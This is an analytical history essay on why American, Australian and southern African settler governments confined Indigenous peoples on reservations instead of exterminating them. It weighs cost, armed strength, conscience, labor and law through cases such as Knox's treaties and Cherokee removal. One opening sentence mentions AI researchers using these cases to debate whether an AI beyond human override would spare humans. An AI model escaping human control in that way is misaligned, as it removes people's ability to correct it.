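# Why settler states confined Indigenous peoples rather than exterminating them

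## The question, the terms and five explanations

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, governments in the United States, Australia and southern Africa took land from Indigenous peoples and passed most of it to settlers. Officials who wanted to clear a district could kill its people, drive them out, buy their land, or confine them to a small part of it. Governments used all four methods, sometimes in one district within a few years. Yet many governments that were strong enough to keep killing stopped, and put the survivors on reservations, on islands or in camps. Historians disagree about why. Some AI researchers now draw on the same cases when they argue about whether an AI system that humans could no longer overrule would let humans live.

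American officials sometimes wrote bluntly about the choice between confining Indigenous peoples and killing them, and *Pensioners upon Our Humanity* (French 2019) collects several of their statements. John M. Washington, governor of New Mexico, wrote in 1849 that Indians must keep within set limits and farm "or be destroyed". Alfred Greenwood, who as Commissioner of Indian Affairs headed the federal bureau in charge of relations with the tribes, wrote in 1859 that the only alternative to settling them in fixed places was "to exterminate them, which the dictates of justice and humanity alike forbid". Washington threatened killing and Greenwood ruled it out, but both treated it as something the government could do, and neither considered leaving people where they were. The government often combined buying tribes' land with confining them. An earlier commissioner, William Medill, proposed in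 1848 to confine each tribe to a small district and pay for its tools and farming lessons with the proceeds from selling its old land.

### The terms

A settler state is a state or colony whose newcomers came to stay and wanted the land itself. In British India, by contrast, a small number of foreigners ruled a large population and profited from its labor and taxes. Scholars disagree about which colonies count as settler states. Schayegh (2024) notes in *Settler colonial studies*, a survey of the academic field of that name, that the field's best-known theorists include only places where settlers became the majority and won independence, chiefly the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most historians also include colonies with a settler minority. The wider definition suits this question better because it covers South Africa and German South West Africa, where whites never became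 the majority. Both cases help explain why governments spare people or destroy them.

Most frontiers were subject to a metropolitan government, a distant authority that could overrule the people on the spot. This was London for the Australian colonies, Berlin for South West Africa, and Washington for an American territory or a new state such as California.

Extermination means killing a whole people or local group, or deliberately causing its death, so a government that deliberately starves the people it confines is exterminating them. Confinement means forcing or pressing a people to live within a bounded area that the state chose or approved. Removal means moving a people beyond the line of settlement, as the United States did from 1830. A cession is a transfer of land by treaty, usually for payment.

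Land set apart for an Indigenous people is called a reservation in the United States and a reserve elsewhere. Not all reserves confined people. In *Imperial or Settler Imperative?*, Reid (2017) sorts the reserves of western Canada and Western Australia by how much control officials had over the people there. Britain's Royal Proclamation of 1763 set aside hunting grounds and left the people there to themselves. Other reserves came with conditions, such as an agreement to build houses or take up farming. Reid uses "institutionalized" only for reserves where people had to live under close official control, as in Western Australia after the Aborigines Act of 1905. On the Canadian prairies, the government demanded a pass from anyone leaving a reserve from 1885, though no statute backed the rule and people often left without a pass.

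American reservations became more restrictive in much the same way. Tribes that the government removed in the 1830s came and went as they pleased and saw few officials. From the 1850s, as French describes, the government drew tighter boundaries, deliberately leaving tribes too little land to live by hunting. By the later 1860s, civilian officials were in charge of Indians inside the boundaries and the army of those outside. Commissioner Francis Walker said in 1872 that the aim was to make Indians "as comfortable on, and as uncomfortable off, their reservations" as the government could.

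In international law, the United Nations convention of 1948 defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures intended to prevent births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group.

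A government can therefore commit genocide without exterminating anyone in the sense used here. Some historians define genocide more narrowly. Adhikari (2014), in *‘We are Determined to Exterminate Them’*, applies the term only where the perpetrators intentionally destroyed a whole group, or so much of it that it could no longer reproduce itself biologically or culturally.

### Who did the confining, and who did the killing

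Few settler governments chose between confinement and extermination and kept to that choice, though the phrase "confined rather than exterminated" suggests they did. California paid volunteer companies to hunt Indians while federal agents were opening reservations in the same state, and the German army in South West Africa put Herero survivors into camps only after it had tried to destroy them. Confinement often came late, for the few who were left. Adhikari (2020), in *We will utterly destroy them… and we will go in and possess*, puts the losses of the Yuki of northern California, and of Aboriginal people in Queensland, at more than nine-tenths. Hunger and disease also killed many people in confinement, and officials sometimes contributed directly. Adhikari counts reservation officials who diverted food meant for starving people among the perpetrators of violence.

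The same article gives a reason to be wary of the phrase "the state", which is that civilians did much of the killing. Farmers, miners and loggers rode out in armed parties for a few days or a couple of weeks, then went back to work. The more remote the frontier, the more such men decided what happened on it. Governments sometimes supported them with money or soldiers, but not always. A government could call off its own troops without stopping the killing, or condemn the killing in public while doing nothing to prevent it.

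Officials also disagreed about whether to isolate Indigenous peoples. In Upper Canada in 1836, the lieutenant governor, Sir Francis Bond Head, set up reserves meant to keep Indigenous people apart from whites. The Mississauga leader Peter Jones traveled to London to denounce the policy, and the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, rejected it in 1838. A parliamentary committee had likewise concluded in 1837 that isolation would hamper the "civilizing" of Indigenous peoples. Reid finds that local governments in Canada and Western Australia had nevertheless built isolating reserves by the end of the century, because settlers put the security of their land and their claim to sovereignty first.

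Two recent models start from this division. The political scientist Lachlan McNamee, whose work Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail* reviews, explains why settler colonies fared differently by treating the state and its settlers as separate actors. For French Algeria, Fiona Barclay, Charlotte Chopin and Martin Evans distinguish six forces, including local authorities, opinion in France and the international climate. Schayegh thinks the same forces affected other settler colonies to differing degrees. If that is right, what stopped the killing may differ for settlers, army officers and ministers, and the explanation that matters is the one that applies to whoever had control at the time.

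### The logic of elimination

In the most influential theory of settler colonialism, the contrast between killing and confining is secondary. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, starts from the need for land. Farming is permanent and feeds a growing population, which needs more land. Anyone already living there is in the way, however they live. Wolfe's best example is the Cherokee of Georgia, who had farms, plantations and a written constitution. These achievements antagonized the state government more than any supposed savagery did, because they were signs that the Cherokee meant to stay.

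Wolfe derives a "logic of elimination" from this. Settler society tries to eliminate Indigenous peoples as groups with a claim to territory, whether by killing them, removing them, dividing tribal land into private plots, or taking children away to raise them as whites. Wolfe writes that the logic requires eliminating the owners of the land, "but not in any particular way". Gentler methods may even work better, since open killing violates the rule of law on which settler society depends. When the United States broke up tribal holdings into individual allotments, Indian land fell from about 155 million acres in 1881 to about 52 million half a century later. Wolfe notes that this transferred land faster than the cavalry had. During the same campaign, the Indian population fell to the lowest level ever recorded.

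Wolfe's account is a good corrective to the idea that reservations were a kindness. It also explains why governments that had confined a people so often came back for more of its land, which mercy alone cannot explain. Its weakness is that "eliminate" covers too much. Tim Rowse, an Australian critic whom Schayegh quotes, points out that Wolfe does not necessarily use the word to mean physically exterminate. Lorenzo Veracini, the other leading theorist of the field, puts extermination, expulsion, incarceration, containment and assimilation under one heading and distinguishes 26 kinds of "transfer". A term that broad fits almost any outcome, so it is little help in predicting which one a government will choose. The historians Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker object that the account is too static. Wolfe called invasion "a structure not an event", and they would rather call it a process.

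Other critics think Wolfe mistook what settlers wanted for what they achieved. Wolfe held that whites accepted the thousands of Choctaw who stayed in Mississippi after removal because, as individual landowners, they were no longer Choctaw. In an essay summarized in Verso Books' *Forum on Patrick Wolfe*, the historian Jean O'Brien traces how Choctaw who accepted individual plots kept their identity, and warns that treating assimilation as elimination hides such strategies of survival. Evidence from Australia also supports these critics. After the 1967 referendum, the government could have ended the "Aboriginal population" on paper by no longer counting Aboriginal people separately. Rowse and Smith, in *The limits of 'elimination' in the politics of population*, find that census policy in those years enlarged it instead.

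Elimination, in Wolfe's wide sense, can take different forms. In PBS's *Worse Than War*, Daniel Jonah Goldhagen lists five that rulers choose among: transformation, repression, expulsion, prevention of reproduction and extermination. The choice mattered to the people concerned because those alive on a reservation, however wretched, could have children, send petitions, go to court and ask for the land back. Wolfe's theory explains why settlers wanted people gone, but his article has only scattered suggestions about why a particular government, in a particular year, chose a method that left them alive. He suggests the choice may have depended on whether there was still room to push people into, whether killing would embarrass a society proud of its laws, and whether anyone needed their labor.

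### Five explanations

Historians and the officials themselves have offered five main reasons, and each leads one to expect a different pattern.

| What stopped the killing | What one should then find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of war | Policy follows the price of fighting; confinement wins where it is cheaper | Governments keep up costly wars, or spare people they could kill cheaply |
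| Indigenous armed strength | Strong peoples get better terms, and lose them as they weaken | Weak peoples do as well as strong ones |
| Conscience | Killing slows where churches, missions and reform societies can see it and reach those in power | Killing goes on under their eyes, or stops where they have no access |
| Need for labor | Employers protect people they want as workers | Settlers kill workers they need, or spare people they have no use for |
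| Law and reputation | Promises hold even when they become expensive | Governments break treaties as soon as the land is worth having |

Cost and armed strength are easy to confuse, since a people that fights well makes war expensive. They can be distinguished when the cost changes for another reason. A new railroad, or the loss of the game that fed a people's fighters, makes a campaign cheaper without changing their courage or skill. Armed strength should also affect the terms a government offers. A government that merely wants to save money will offer as little as it can, while one that has lost a war may have to give up forts or put guarantees in writing. Conscience and law are just as hard to tell apart in the speeches of the time. A treaty is a fair test of the legal explanation only when no humanitarian lobby (the churches, missions and reform societies in the table) is pressing the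 government to keep it.

The labor explanation has the clearest theory behind it. The genocide scholar Colin Tatz argued, and Wolfe agreed, that apartheid South Africa was not genocidal because it depended on African workers. Wolfe also considered what happens when such dependence declines. Enslaved people in the United States were valuable property, so owners killed them only in extreme cases. After emancipation, white society no longer needed Black Americans for some purposes, and large-scale lynching followed. Even while workers are needed, their usefulness protects them poorly. In the Congo Free State, King Leopold's managers wanted as much African labor as they could extract, yet hundreds of thousands of people died, perhaps millions. Schayegh cites the case to show how far exploitation and killing overlapped. An employer who can easily replace workers can work them to death, so the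 labor explanation predicts at most that a population will survive, not that the individuals in it will.

The five causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Adhikari finds that hunter-gatherers fared worst where they met stock farmers producing for world markets. The farmers needed vast pastures and few workers, so they put little value on the labor of the people they displaced. Those people lived in small, scattered bands, the colonial state was weak, and settlers had guns and wide freedom to use them. This pattern fits explanations based on labor, on the balance of armed strength, and on restraint by a distant government. Cases where the causes favored different outcomes are better evidence, especially those where one motive weakened while the others held steady.

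### Reasons and excuses

Officials explained themselves at length, but their explanations are hard to use as evidence. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs wrote annual reports for the Congress that funded his work, so he had good reason to give whatever arguments would secure money. Some of the language also reads like an attempt to avoid blame. Commissioner Luke Lea wrote in 1852 that the "onward pressure of the whites" was teaching Indians to change their way of life "or cease to live at all", as though nobody in particular would be responsible for their deaths. Historians of the period still disagree about how much of the benevolence was real. Edmund Danziger concluded that "civilizing" Indians mattered clearly less to officials than clearing land for whites. French replies that officials could not separate the two aims, since an Indian who became an ordinary citizen would also give up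 any special claim to the land. Both may be right, and because the policy served both greed and conscience, it is poor evidence of which motive officials had.

What officials did is better evidence of their motives than the reasons they gave, especially what they did after those reasons no longer applied. An official who says he is feeding people to save money, and continues when soldiers would be cheaper, probably has some other motive. Even a false reason is evidence about its intended audience, though. If Greenwood had to invoke justice and humanity, he expected his readers to care about them or to want to seem to.

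The historical record also tends to understate the killing. Settlers largely wrote the history of their own conquests, and Adhikari observes that they routinely denied or played down the violence afterwards. Frontier newspapers and letters contain many calls for extermination, which show what people were willing to condone but do not prove that anyone carried it out. A band that ranchers wiped out in a week signed no treaty, drew no rations and left few or no survivors to give evidence. The fullest records come from places where people survived to bargain and complain, so a count of documented cases will make governments look more sparing than they were.

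## The early United States buys land by treaty, 1789–1830

In June 1789, less than two months after George Washington became president, Secretary of War Henry Knox set out in writing two ways to stop settlers and Indians from raiding each other along the Wabash River, in what is now Indiana. The government could raise an army and extirpate the hostile tribes "entirely", or it could make treaties that fixed the tribes' rights and boundaries and keep them strictly, which meant punishing whites who broke them.

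Knox recommended treaties. He argued that the Indians owned the land because they had occupied it first, so the United States could take it only with their free consent or by conquest in a just war. He meant this to hold even if the army had all the force it needed. He also appealed to the nation's character, arguing that a country that wanted a reputation for justice would refuse to profit by injuring a neighbor, "however contemptible and weak." Taken literally, both arguments applied to weak tribes as much as strong ones.

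Knox discussed the cost of war only after this. The Wabash tribes had 1,500 to 2,000 warriors, and an expedition to extirpate them or destroy their towns would need at least 2,500 men. The United States had fewer than 600 regular soldiers on the frontier. Raising, feeding and equipping another 1,900 men for six months would cost $200,000, far more than the government could spare. Knox did not clearly separate killing the tribes from driving them out, and elsewhere in the report he wrote of their "destruction or expulsion", but the government could not afford either.

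Knox wrote in the report that it would be unjust to attack the tribes before inviting them to a treaty, but that the United States could punish them as it thought proper if they kept raiding afterwards. He also admitted that the frontier's representatives would have sent an expedition at once, even an inadequate one.

Knox also expected buying land by treaty to get cheaper, because game would grow scarce as white settlement neared the treaty boundaries, and hunters would then sell more land "for small considerations". He thought the Indians would probably dwindle to a very small number within about fifty years. *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades's legal history of how the United States acquired Indian land, quotes a 1783 letter to Congress in which General Philip Schuyler of New York had made a similar prediction. Schuyler wrote that the lack of game would make the Indians sell and move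 away, or else die out and leave the land to the United States without even the expense of a purchase. Washington agreed with Schuyler that year in *Letter from George Washington to James Duane*, and added that advancing settlement would make "the savage as the wolf" retire.

So the men who preferred purchase to war did not expect many of the sellers' grandchildren to be alive. They were partly wrong about the reason, because many eastern tribes grew corn, beans and squash, as Kades points out, and did not use their land only for hunting. But the tribes did depend on game for much of their food and clothing, and settlers quickly destroyed the game. Farmers cleared the forest, their cattle and hogs competed with the deer, and white hunters killed for skins alone. William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, estimated in 1801 that one white hunter destroyed more game than five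 Indians.

### Paying for land already claimed

A few years before Knox's report, Congress had claimed that the United States owned this land outright because Britain had given up the country east of the Mississippi in the peace treaty of 1783. American commissioners dictated treaties on that basis to the tribes, most of which had fought on the British side, and left them whatever land Congress thought fit. In December 1786 a confederation of tribes, meeting at a Huron village, answered that they were still the only rightful owners. In July 1788 Congress voted money to buy out Indian claims to land that the earlier treaties had already taken, and in January 1789 its officials completed the purchase at Fort Harmar, on the Ohio River. Knox treated the payment as an admission that the Indians had owned the land all along.

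Congress backed down mainly because it could not enforce the claim. *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, Eric Foner's 2006 review of Stuart Banner's book of the same name, quotes a member who thought it would cost much less to win the Indians' good opinion "than to pay men for destroying them". Washington had warned in 1783 that the Six Nations of New York would fight again before they let anyone seize their whole country. He thought they would probably give up part of it in a bargain, which was "the cheapest way of coming at it".

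Between the tribes' protest and the payment, Congress passed the Northwest Ordinance of July 1787 to govern and settle the country north of the Ohio. In one clause, Congress promised the Indians "the utmost good faith" and said nobody would take their land without their consent, with an exception for "just and lawful wars authorized by Congress". The rest of the ordinance sets out how the same country would become three to five new states. Congress could make both promises only if it expected the tribes to sell their land.

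*Request for estimate of expenses for treating with Wabash Indians*, in the Papers of the War Department, shows that Knox's office asked for two figures three days before he finished his report on the tribes' ownership rights. One was the cost of the food and presents needed to make peace. The other was the price that would persuade the tribes to sell enough land to extend the Fort Harmar boundary west to the Mississippi. According to the archive's summary of *Regarding Treaties with Indians at Mississippi and Wabash and Miami*, Arthur St. Clair, the governor of the Northwest Territory, replied that nobody could judge the second figure.

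In January 1790 Knox told Washington, in *General Statement of Indian Policy*, that a comparison of costs would show "the infinite economy" of conciliation over hostility. rharless (2011), writing under the same title on an archive's website, quotes an earlier letter in which Knox estimated that managing the Indians peacefully would cost an average of $15,000 a year for fifty years. At that rate, one six-month expedition to the Wabash would have cost as much as thirteen years of peace. Presents to the tribes also had a strategic use, since Indians who got nothing from the United States might turn to the neighboring British and Spanish colonies.

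Treaties cost more than estimated. The Papers of the War Department's *Expenses on Indian treaties and presents* puts the cost of a single treaty, with the Creeks in 1790, at $20,583, and later presents to the Creeks and Cherokees at about $40,000 more. Fighting the Creeks would still have cost far more. By Knox's count, the Creeks and their neighbors south of the Ohio had close to 14,000 warriors. In November 1789, Knox had to explain in *War Office [to] the Governor of Georgia* that almost every soldier was needed in the northwest, and that Washington dreaded the deaths and expense of a Creek war.

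### War in the Ohio country

Within eighteen months of receiving this advice, the government was at war north of the Ohio. Many of the tribes there rejected the Fort Harmar sale, saying the signers had no authority to make it, and the raids continued. In June 1790 Knox wrote to General Josiah Harmar that the only remedy left for one band of raiders was to extirpate them, if possible. Harmar marched that autumn and lost badly. According to the editors' note in Rotunda's *To Henry Knox, 19 November 1790* (2017), close to 50 regulars died in one fight and 68 militiamen were dead or missing, against about 40 Indian dead.

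The following summer the army sent two expeditions against the Wabash Indians, as Washington told Congress in *Wabash Indians*. The government also tried to show that it had offered peace first. A newspaper of March 1792, preserved in Georgia Historic Newspapers, printed the government's account of the messages it had sent the year before. One pair of envoys, Colonel Proctor and the Seneca leader Cornplanter, never reached the Miami village. Knox had said that justice required an invitation to peace before an attack. The government sent invitations, but it did not wait for the tribes to receive them all before it attacked.

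On November 4, 1791, Indians from several tribes surprised St. Clair's army on the upper Wabash and killed more than 600 soldiers. No Native American force ever inflicted a heavier defeat on the United States Army. St. Clair had about 1,400 men in camp, far fewer than the 2,500 Knox had thought necessary for the Wabash tribes alone. According to the archive's summary of Knox's *Reasons for Going to War with the Northwestern Indians*, Washington asked Knox in January 1792 to explain the war publicly, because the public had to know the reasons for its sacrifices.

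Congress then found the money it had lacked in 1789. It authorized an army of more than 5,000 men, and army spending passed $1 million in 1792 and stayed above that level through 1796. Some of this went to other frontiers and to putting down a tax revolt in Pennsylvania in 1794, but the war still cost several times the $200,000 that Knox had called impossible. The government paid once soldiers had died and western settlement was in doubt, which suggests that expense alone had not kept the peace. It also stood to get much of the money back because, as Foner notes, it expected a large part of its income to come from selling Indian land to farmers.

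General Anthony Wayne defeated the confederated tribes at Fallen Timbers in August 1794 and burned their cornfields. A year later, in the Treaty of Greenville, the tribes ceded most of what is now Ohio. The United States gave them $20,000 in goods and promised $9,500 a year. It also gave up its claim to most of the remaining land north of the Ohio, which the tribes could keep for as long as they liked but could sell only to the United States. Foner asks whether such a treaty was a purchase or a conquest. It had features of both, as the price suggests. The United States had won the last battle, but it paid much more than the $6,000 in goods it had given the Ohio tribes at Fort Harmar for much the same land. The tribes had destroyed one of its armies before their defeat at Fallen Timbers.

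In 1814, after Andrew Jackson crushed the part of the Creek nation that was at war with the United States, he imposed a peace that took more than 20 million acres in Georgia and Alabama as compensation for the cost of the campaign. Much of that land belonged to Creeks who had fought on his side. The contrast with the peace at Greenville fits the explanation based on armed strength better than the one based on honor.

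### Punishing the whites

Knox's proposal that the government enforce treaties against its own citizens is a better test of his sincerity than his proposal to buy land, because buying land saved money, while policing settlers required spending and lost votes. In July 1789 Knox reported in *General Knox, Secretary of War, to the President of the United States* that frontier whites had "entirely disregarded" a 1785 treaty with the Cherokee, leaving the Cherokee in a deplorable state.

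Five years later little had changed. Four months after Fallen Timbers, Knox wrote in *Report on Indian Affairs* that a principal cause of Indian wars was that too many frontier whites wanted to seize land "by force or fraud". Frontier juries would not convict a white man for killing an Indian. Knox asked for military posts on the Indian side of the boundary, with 1,500 soldiers for the southern frontier, and for a law putting armed whites who invaded Indian land under military justice. The Senate had already passed such a provision, but the House of Representatives had rejected it.

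The report is the best evidence that Knox, at least, meant what he said about honor. Although the northern war was nearly won and he was leaving office within days, he still argued that American power created a duty to treat the Indians with kindness. He compared his country's record unfavorably with the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, because nearly all the Indians in the most populous parts of the Union were gone. He also had practical reasons, above all the 14,000 southern warriors and their European friends. The House had heard all these arguments and still would not put white trespassers under military law.

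### Jefferson's farmers

By the time Thomas Jefferson was president, the government no longer had much to fear from most eastern tribes. In February 1803, he explained how it would acquire their land in a private letter, *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, where he could speak more freely than in official instructions. Because game was running out, the government would teach the Indians to farm and weave. He expected that a family living from a small farm would see that it had no use for a large forest, and would sell the forest to pay for tools and other goods. To speed up these sales, government trading houses would sell goods at cost and drive out private traders. Jefferson would be "glad to see the good and influential individuals among them run in debt", because debtors who could not pay became willing to give up land.

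In a letter the same month, reproduced in the University of Groningen's *To Benjamin Hawkins*, Jefferson called this a "coincidence of interests" because the Indians would need less land just as the whites needed more. He told Harrison that the Indians would eventually become citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. Either way, they would no longer hold land as tribes in the east. Besides goodwill, he relied on American strength, writing that the Indians must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". If a tribe went to war, the government would take its whole country and drive the tribe across the Mississippi as an example to others.

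Knox had waited for hunger to make tribes sell their land, and Jefferson also used debt to press them to sell. They did not propose to kill people who refused, and they had no plan for a tribe that took up farming and then decided to keep its land.

### From owners to occupants

*How the Indians Lost Their Land*, Banner's history of these transactions, argues that a sale could be neither free nor simply forced, because the balance of power decided how land changed hands and whites set more of the rules as they grew stronger. James Oberly's 2006 review of the book, which has the same title, sets out its three periods. Until 1763, English law treated Indians as full owners who could sell to anyone. After the Royal Proclamation of that year, only a tribe could sell, and only to the Crown or later the United States. By 1823, American law granted Indians only a right to occupy the land.

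Banner explains the change partly by who had an interest in Indian ownership. Colonists who bought land from Indians needed the sellers' title to be good, while speculators who got land from the government did not care what the Indians had owned. In Foner's summary, independence made things worse because power passed from officials in London, who wanted to avoid frontier wars, to governments that answered to voters who wanted land.

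Private investors bought land from the Illinois and Piankeshaw tribes in 1773 and 1775. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), their successors asked the Supreme Court to uphold the purchases against a man whose title came from the United States. Chief Justice Marshall ruled against them. He reasoned that European discovery had given the discovering nation the ultimate title to the soil, which had passed to the United States. The Indians could occupy the land, but only the government could end their right to it, by purchase or conquest. Kades points out that the rule also kept prices down, because a seller with one lawful buyer cannot invite competing bids.

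Marshall called the claim to own an inhabited country by discovering it "extravagant", but wrote that conquest gives a title that the conqueror's courts cannot deny. His ruling revived much of the doctrine that Congress had dropped in 1788. By then, the tribes east of the Mississippi had far less power to dispute it. Marshall wrote that public opinion normally requires a conqueror to treat the conquered humanely, and that a ruler who ignores it risks both his fame and his power. But he thought the usual rules could not apply to the Indians, whom he considered too fierce to absorb or to govern. He wrote that Britain had protected Indian land in 1763 because the tribes were "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded".

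Treaty-making became more coercive in the same years. When the Creek leaders refused to sell their Georgia land in 1824, American negotiators bribed a faction under William McIntosh to sign it away. The Creeks executed McIntosh for treason, but the government used the signed treaty as leverage, and the legitimate leaders soon sold.

### What honor added

Kades concludes that honor had little to do with the treaty purchases. The colonists and the United States chose whatever method was cheapest, he argues, and would have been more brutal if brutality had cost less. (A later section covers his economic model.) Felix Cohen, who founded the study of American Indian law, thought the opposite. He wrote that by the end of the eighteenth century whites east of the Mississippi outnumbered Indians at least twenty to one, and that the country kept buying land even though it had an army of veterans it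 could have used against the Indians. Kades answers that Harmar's and St. Clair's campaigns had shown how expensive war was.

For the years up to 1795, Kades is surely right. The United States had fewer than 600 regulars on the frontier when Knox wrote, not the army ready to break the tribes that Cohen imagines. The later period is harder to judge. Even an easy war costs more than a few cents an acre, so the government's continued purchases after it grew strong do not prove that it had scruples. The absence of a campaign of extermination does not prove it either, since Kades argues that killing the sellers would have gained the government little that it could not buy cheaply. When acting honorably required a sacrifice, as it did in punishing settlers, Congress usually declined to make it.

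Cost does not fully explain the treaties. A government concerned only with cost had no need to send peace envoys to tribes it was about to attack, or to get signatures from people it had already beaten. Foner calls these treaties a charade and says that the obsession with them "cries out for explanation". Part of the explanation must be that officials, and the public they answered to, wanted to believe they bought land honestly. This gave the tribes some leverage, because they could refuse to sign.

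The Cherokee refused to sell their land throughout the 1820s. In 1830, as Georgia worked to expel them, its governor described treaties as expedients for getting "ignorant, intractable, and savage people" to yield without bloodshed what civilized peoples had a right to possess. Congress similarly described payment for Indian land as a substitute for the sword that "humanity and expediency have imposed". As long as tribes sold cheaply, nobody in Washington had to decide whether humanity or expediency mattered more. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830.

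## From removal to reservations, 1830–1860

The Removal Act let the president offer eastern tribes land beyond the Mississippi in exchange for the land they held. Malin (1921) points out in *Indian Policy and Westward Expansion* how vague the act was about where they would go. The new land had to lie outside every state and organized territory, and the president would choose it. In theory nobody had to leave, since the offer was for tribes that "may choose to exchange" their lands. Congress set aside $500,000 to carry out the act.

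President Andrew Jackson presented removal as a rescue. In his first annual message, in December 1829, he argued that contact with whites had ruined the Mohegan, the Narragansett and the Delaware, and that the Choctaw, Cherokee and Creek would meet the same fate if they stayed inside the states. He said humanity and national honor required the government to prevent it. He also argued that tribes could not claim tracts they had neither lived on nor improved merely because they had, in a phrase French quotes, "passed them in the chase".

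Church groups and many northern congressmen opposed the removal bill. In *Congressional bill to remove Indians*, John Bell, the chairman of the House committee on Indian affairs, acknowledged that many people thought the "honor and character of the country" depended on what Congress did. Opponents replied to Jackson that the government could save the tribes by enforcing its own treaties against Georgia. The House passed the bill by 102 to 97.

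Both sides expected settlers to destroy the tribes if nobody intervened, but they disagreed about whom the government should move. Knox had wanted soldiers on the boundary to keep whites out, while Jackson assumed that whites would come.

### Georgia and the Cherokee

Georgia extended state law over Cherokee country without waiting for the Cherokee to decide whether to leave. It declared Cherokee laws void and restricted the right of Cherokees to testify against whites. It also claimed that some of the land had belonged to the Creeks, who had already sold their land. In *Gov. Forsyth's Message* of November 1829, the governor reported that a state commissioner had collected evidence on the old boundary between the two tribes, and that this evidence had convinced him where the line ran.

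In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and held that the Supreme Court could not hear the Cherokee's suit because the tribes were not foreign states. A year later, the Court heard the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labor for living among the Cherokee without a state license. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the governor pardoned him in January 1833, and Jackson did nothing to make the state respect the ruling.

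In December 1835 a small faction of Cherokee signed a treaty that sold all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for $5 million. Most of the nation protested, but the Senate approved it by one vote more than it needed. In 1838 soldiers drove about 16,000 Cherokee into camps and then sent them west. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 died, many in the camps, though nobody kept a full count.

The Cherokee had treaties, a favorable court judgment and allies in the churches, but they still lost their land. This is strong evidence that law did not restrain the government once the land was valuable, but weaker evidence about whether law restrained killing. The officials who organized the march intended to remove the Cherokee, not to kill them, but they continued the march as people died.

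### What the Seminole cost

The Seminole of Florida fought removal. They numbered perhaps 5,000, counting the Black families, many of them escaped slaves, who lived among them. In December 1835 they killed nearly all of a column of just over 100 soldiers, and the war that followed lasted until 1842. About 1,500 soldiers died, most from disease. Estimates of the war's cost usually run from $30 million to $40 million, at least sixty times what Congress had set aside for removing every tribe in the east. The army sent roughly 4,000 people west, at $7,500 or more each.

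The army had not removed all the Seminole from Florida when its commander there declared the war over in August 1842. He did so without a treaty and let the last few hundred stay on an informal reservation in the southwest of the peninsula. Officers later offered individuals between $100 and $10,000 to leave, according to the Office of Indian Affairs' *Annual report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, for the year 1851*. Commissioner Luke Lea complained that the Seminole now expected at least as much, and he hired a private contractor who would profit only if he succeeded in removing them. Most of the remaining Seminole had left by 1859, after another war.

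The Seminoles, who fought, kept a foothold in Florida for years after the government had expelled the Cherokees, who had gone to court. Armed strength was probably not the only reason. Few settlers wanted the swamps of southern Florida, while Georgians wanted Cherokee farms and the gold that prospectors had found near them. But officials learned from the war how much it took to hunt down a small people in difficult country, and they cited it when they had to deal with much larger tribes on the Great Plains.

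### The country fills up behind them

Removal depended on having somewhere to put people. Lewis Cass, Jackson's Secretary of War, proposed in 1831 to open the new policy with a "solemn declaration" that the western country would belong to the tribes for as long as they or their descendants lived there. A Senate committee argued in 1836 that this promise would be easy to keep. It believed nobody could live in the country farther west, so whites would never surround the tribes, who would be in "a place which will ever remain on the outside". The committee also liked that Indians who raided the settlements would have no refuge to the west.

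Within about twelve years the United States had acquired Texas, Oregon, California and the Southwest, and the land to which it had removed the tribes now lay in the middle of the country. Malin reports that about 1,000 emigrants made the overland journey across it in 1843. In 1849, after the discovery of gold in California, someone at Fort Kearny on the Platte River counted 5,516 wagons by the end of June, carrying an estimated 20,000 people. The emigrants killed or scattered the buffalo, and their animals ate the grass. One *Report of the Commissioner* from these years admitted that nobody had anticipated such traffic when the government settled the tribes there, and called it "absolutely necessary" to move the tribes off the emigrants' paths.

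Malin thinks the demand for routes and farmland largely determined what came next. In 1845 Thomas Harvey, the Indian superintendent at St. Louis, had asked the government without success to buy a right of way for the Oregon road, as it had for the road to Santa Fe. Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois, who had a larger aim, introduced bill after bill from 1844 to organize the country along the Platte as a territory. He later explained that the bills were notice to the Secretary of War not to settle any more Indians there.

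### Medill's two colonies

William Medill's 1848 plan to keep each tribe within a small district also included a map. As French describes it, Medill wanted two large "colonies", one around the headwaters of the Mississippi and the other west of Missouri and Arkansas, with an open path for emigrants between them. He expected to persuade the tribes largely through hunger, because the adults would have to farm as game ran out inside the small districts. In Medill's plan, the loss of game, which Jefferson had counted on to make Indians sell land, would keep them on what was left.

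Medill called this a "wise and beneficent system", and he may have believed it, but his own dealings were less benevolent. In October 1848 he bought the Menominee tribe's land in Wisconsin for $350,000, less than two-thirds of the maximum he was authorized to pay. He told Washington that he had acquired about four million acres, but the chiefs later said in a petition that he had told them they owned between one and a half and two and a half million. They also said he had threatened to remove them by force and to replace any chief who refused to sign. Two Quakers who investigated concluded that the Menominee had to choose between accepting his terms and being expelled without payment.

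As commissioner, Lea rejected the Menominee's legal case but recommended letting them stay in Wisconsin because they were poor, harmless and unwilling to go to Minnesota. He added that white settlers would not need the Wisconsin tract "for many years to come", but would soon want the Minnesota land that the tribe would give up in return.

### Lea's reasons

In his 1851 report, Lea asked Congress for money to move a few of the tribes living just beyond Missouri and Iowa. He wrote that the move would "throw open a wide extent of country" to settlers and was also the only practicable way to save those tribes from extinction. Otherwise, he warned, emigrants would take their land and drive them out "to perish on the plains", and the country would carry "an abiding reproach". He saw no conflict between opening the land to settlers, saving the tribes and protecting the country's reputation.

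That summer Lea and Alexander Ramsey, the governor of Minnesota Territory, bought a tract larger than New York State from the eastern Sioux. They explained that thousands of settlers were waiting to rush in. If the government did not buy the land, they said, it would have to either admit that it could not protect the Indians or eject thousands of its own citizens by force, which the two men never considered doing.

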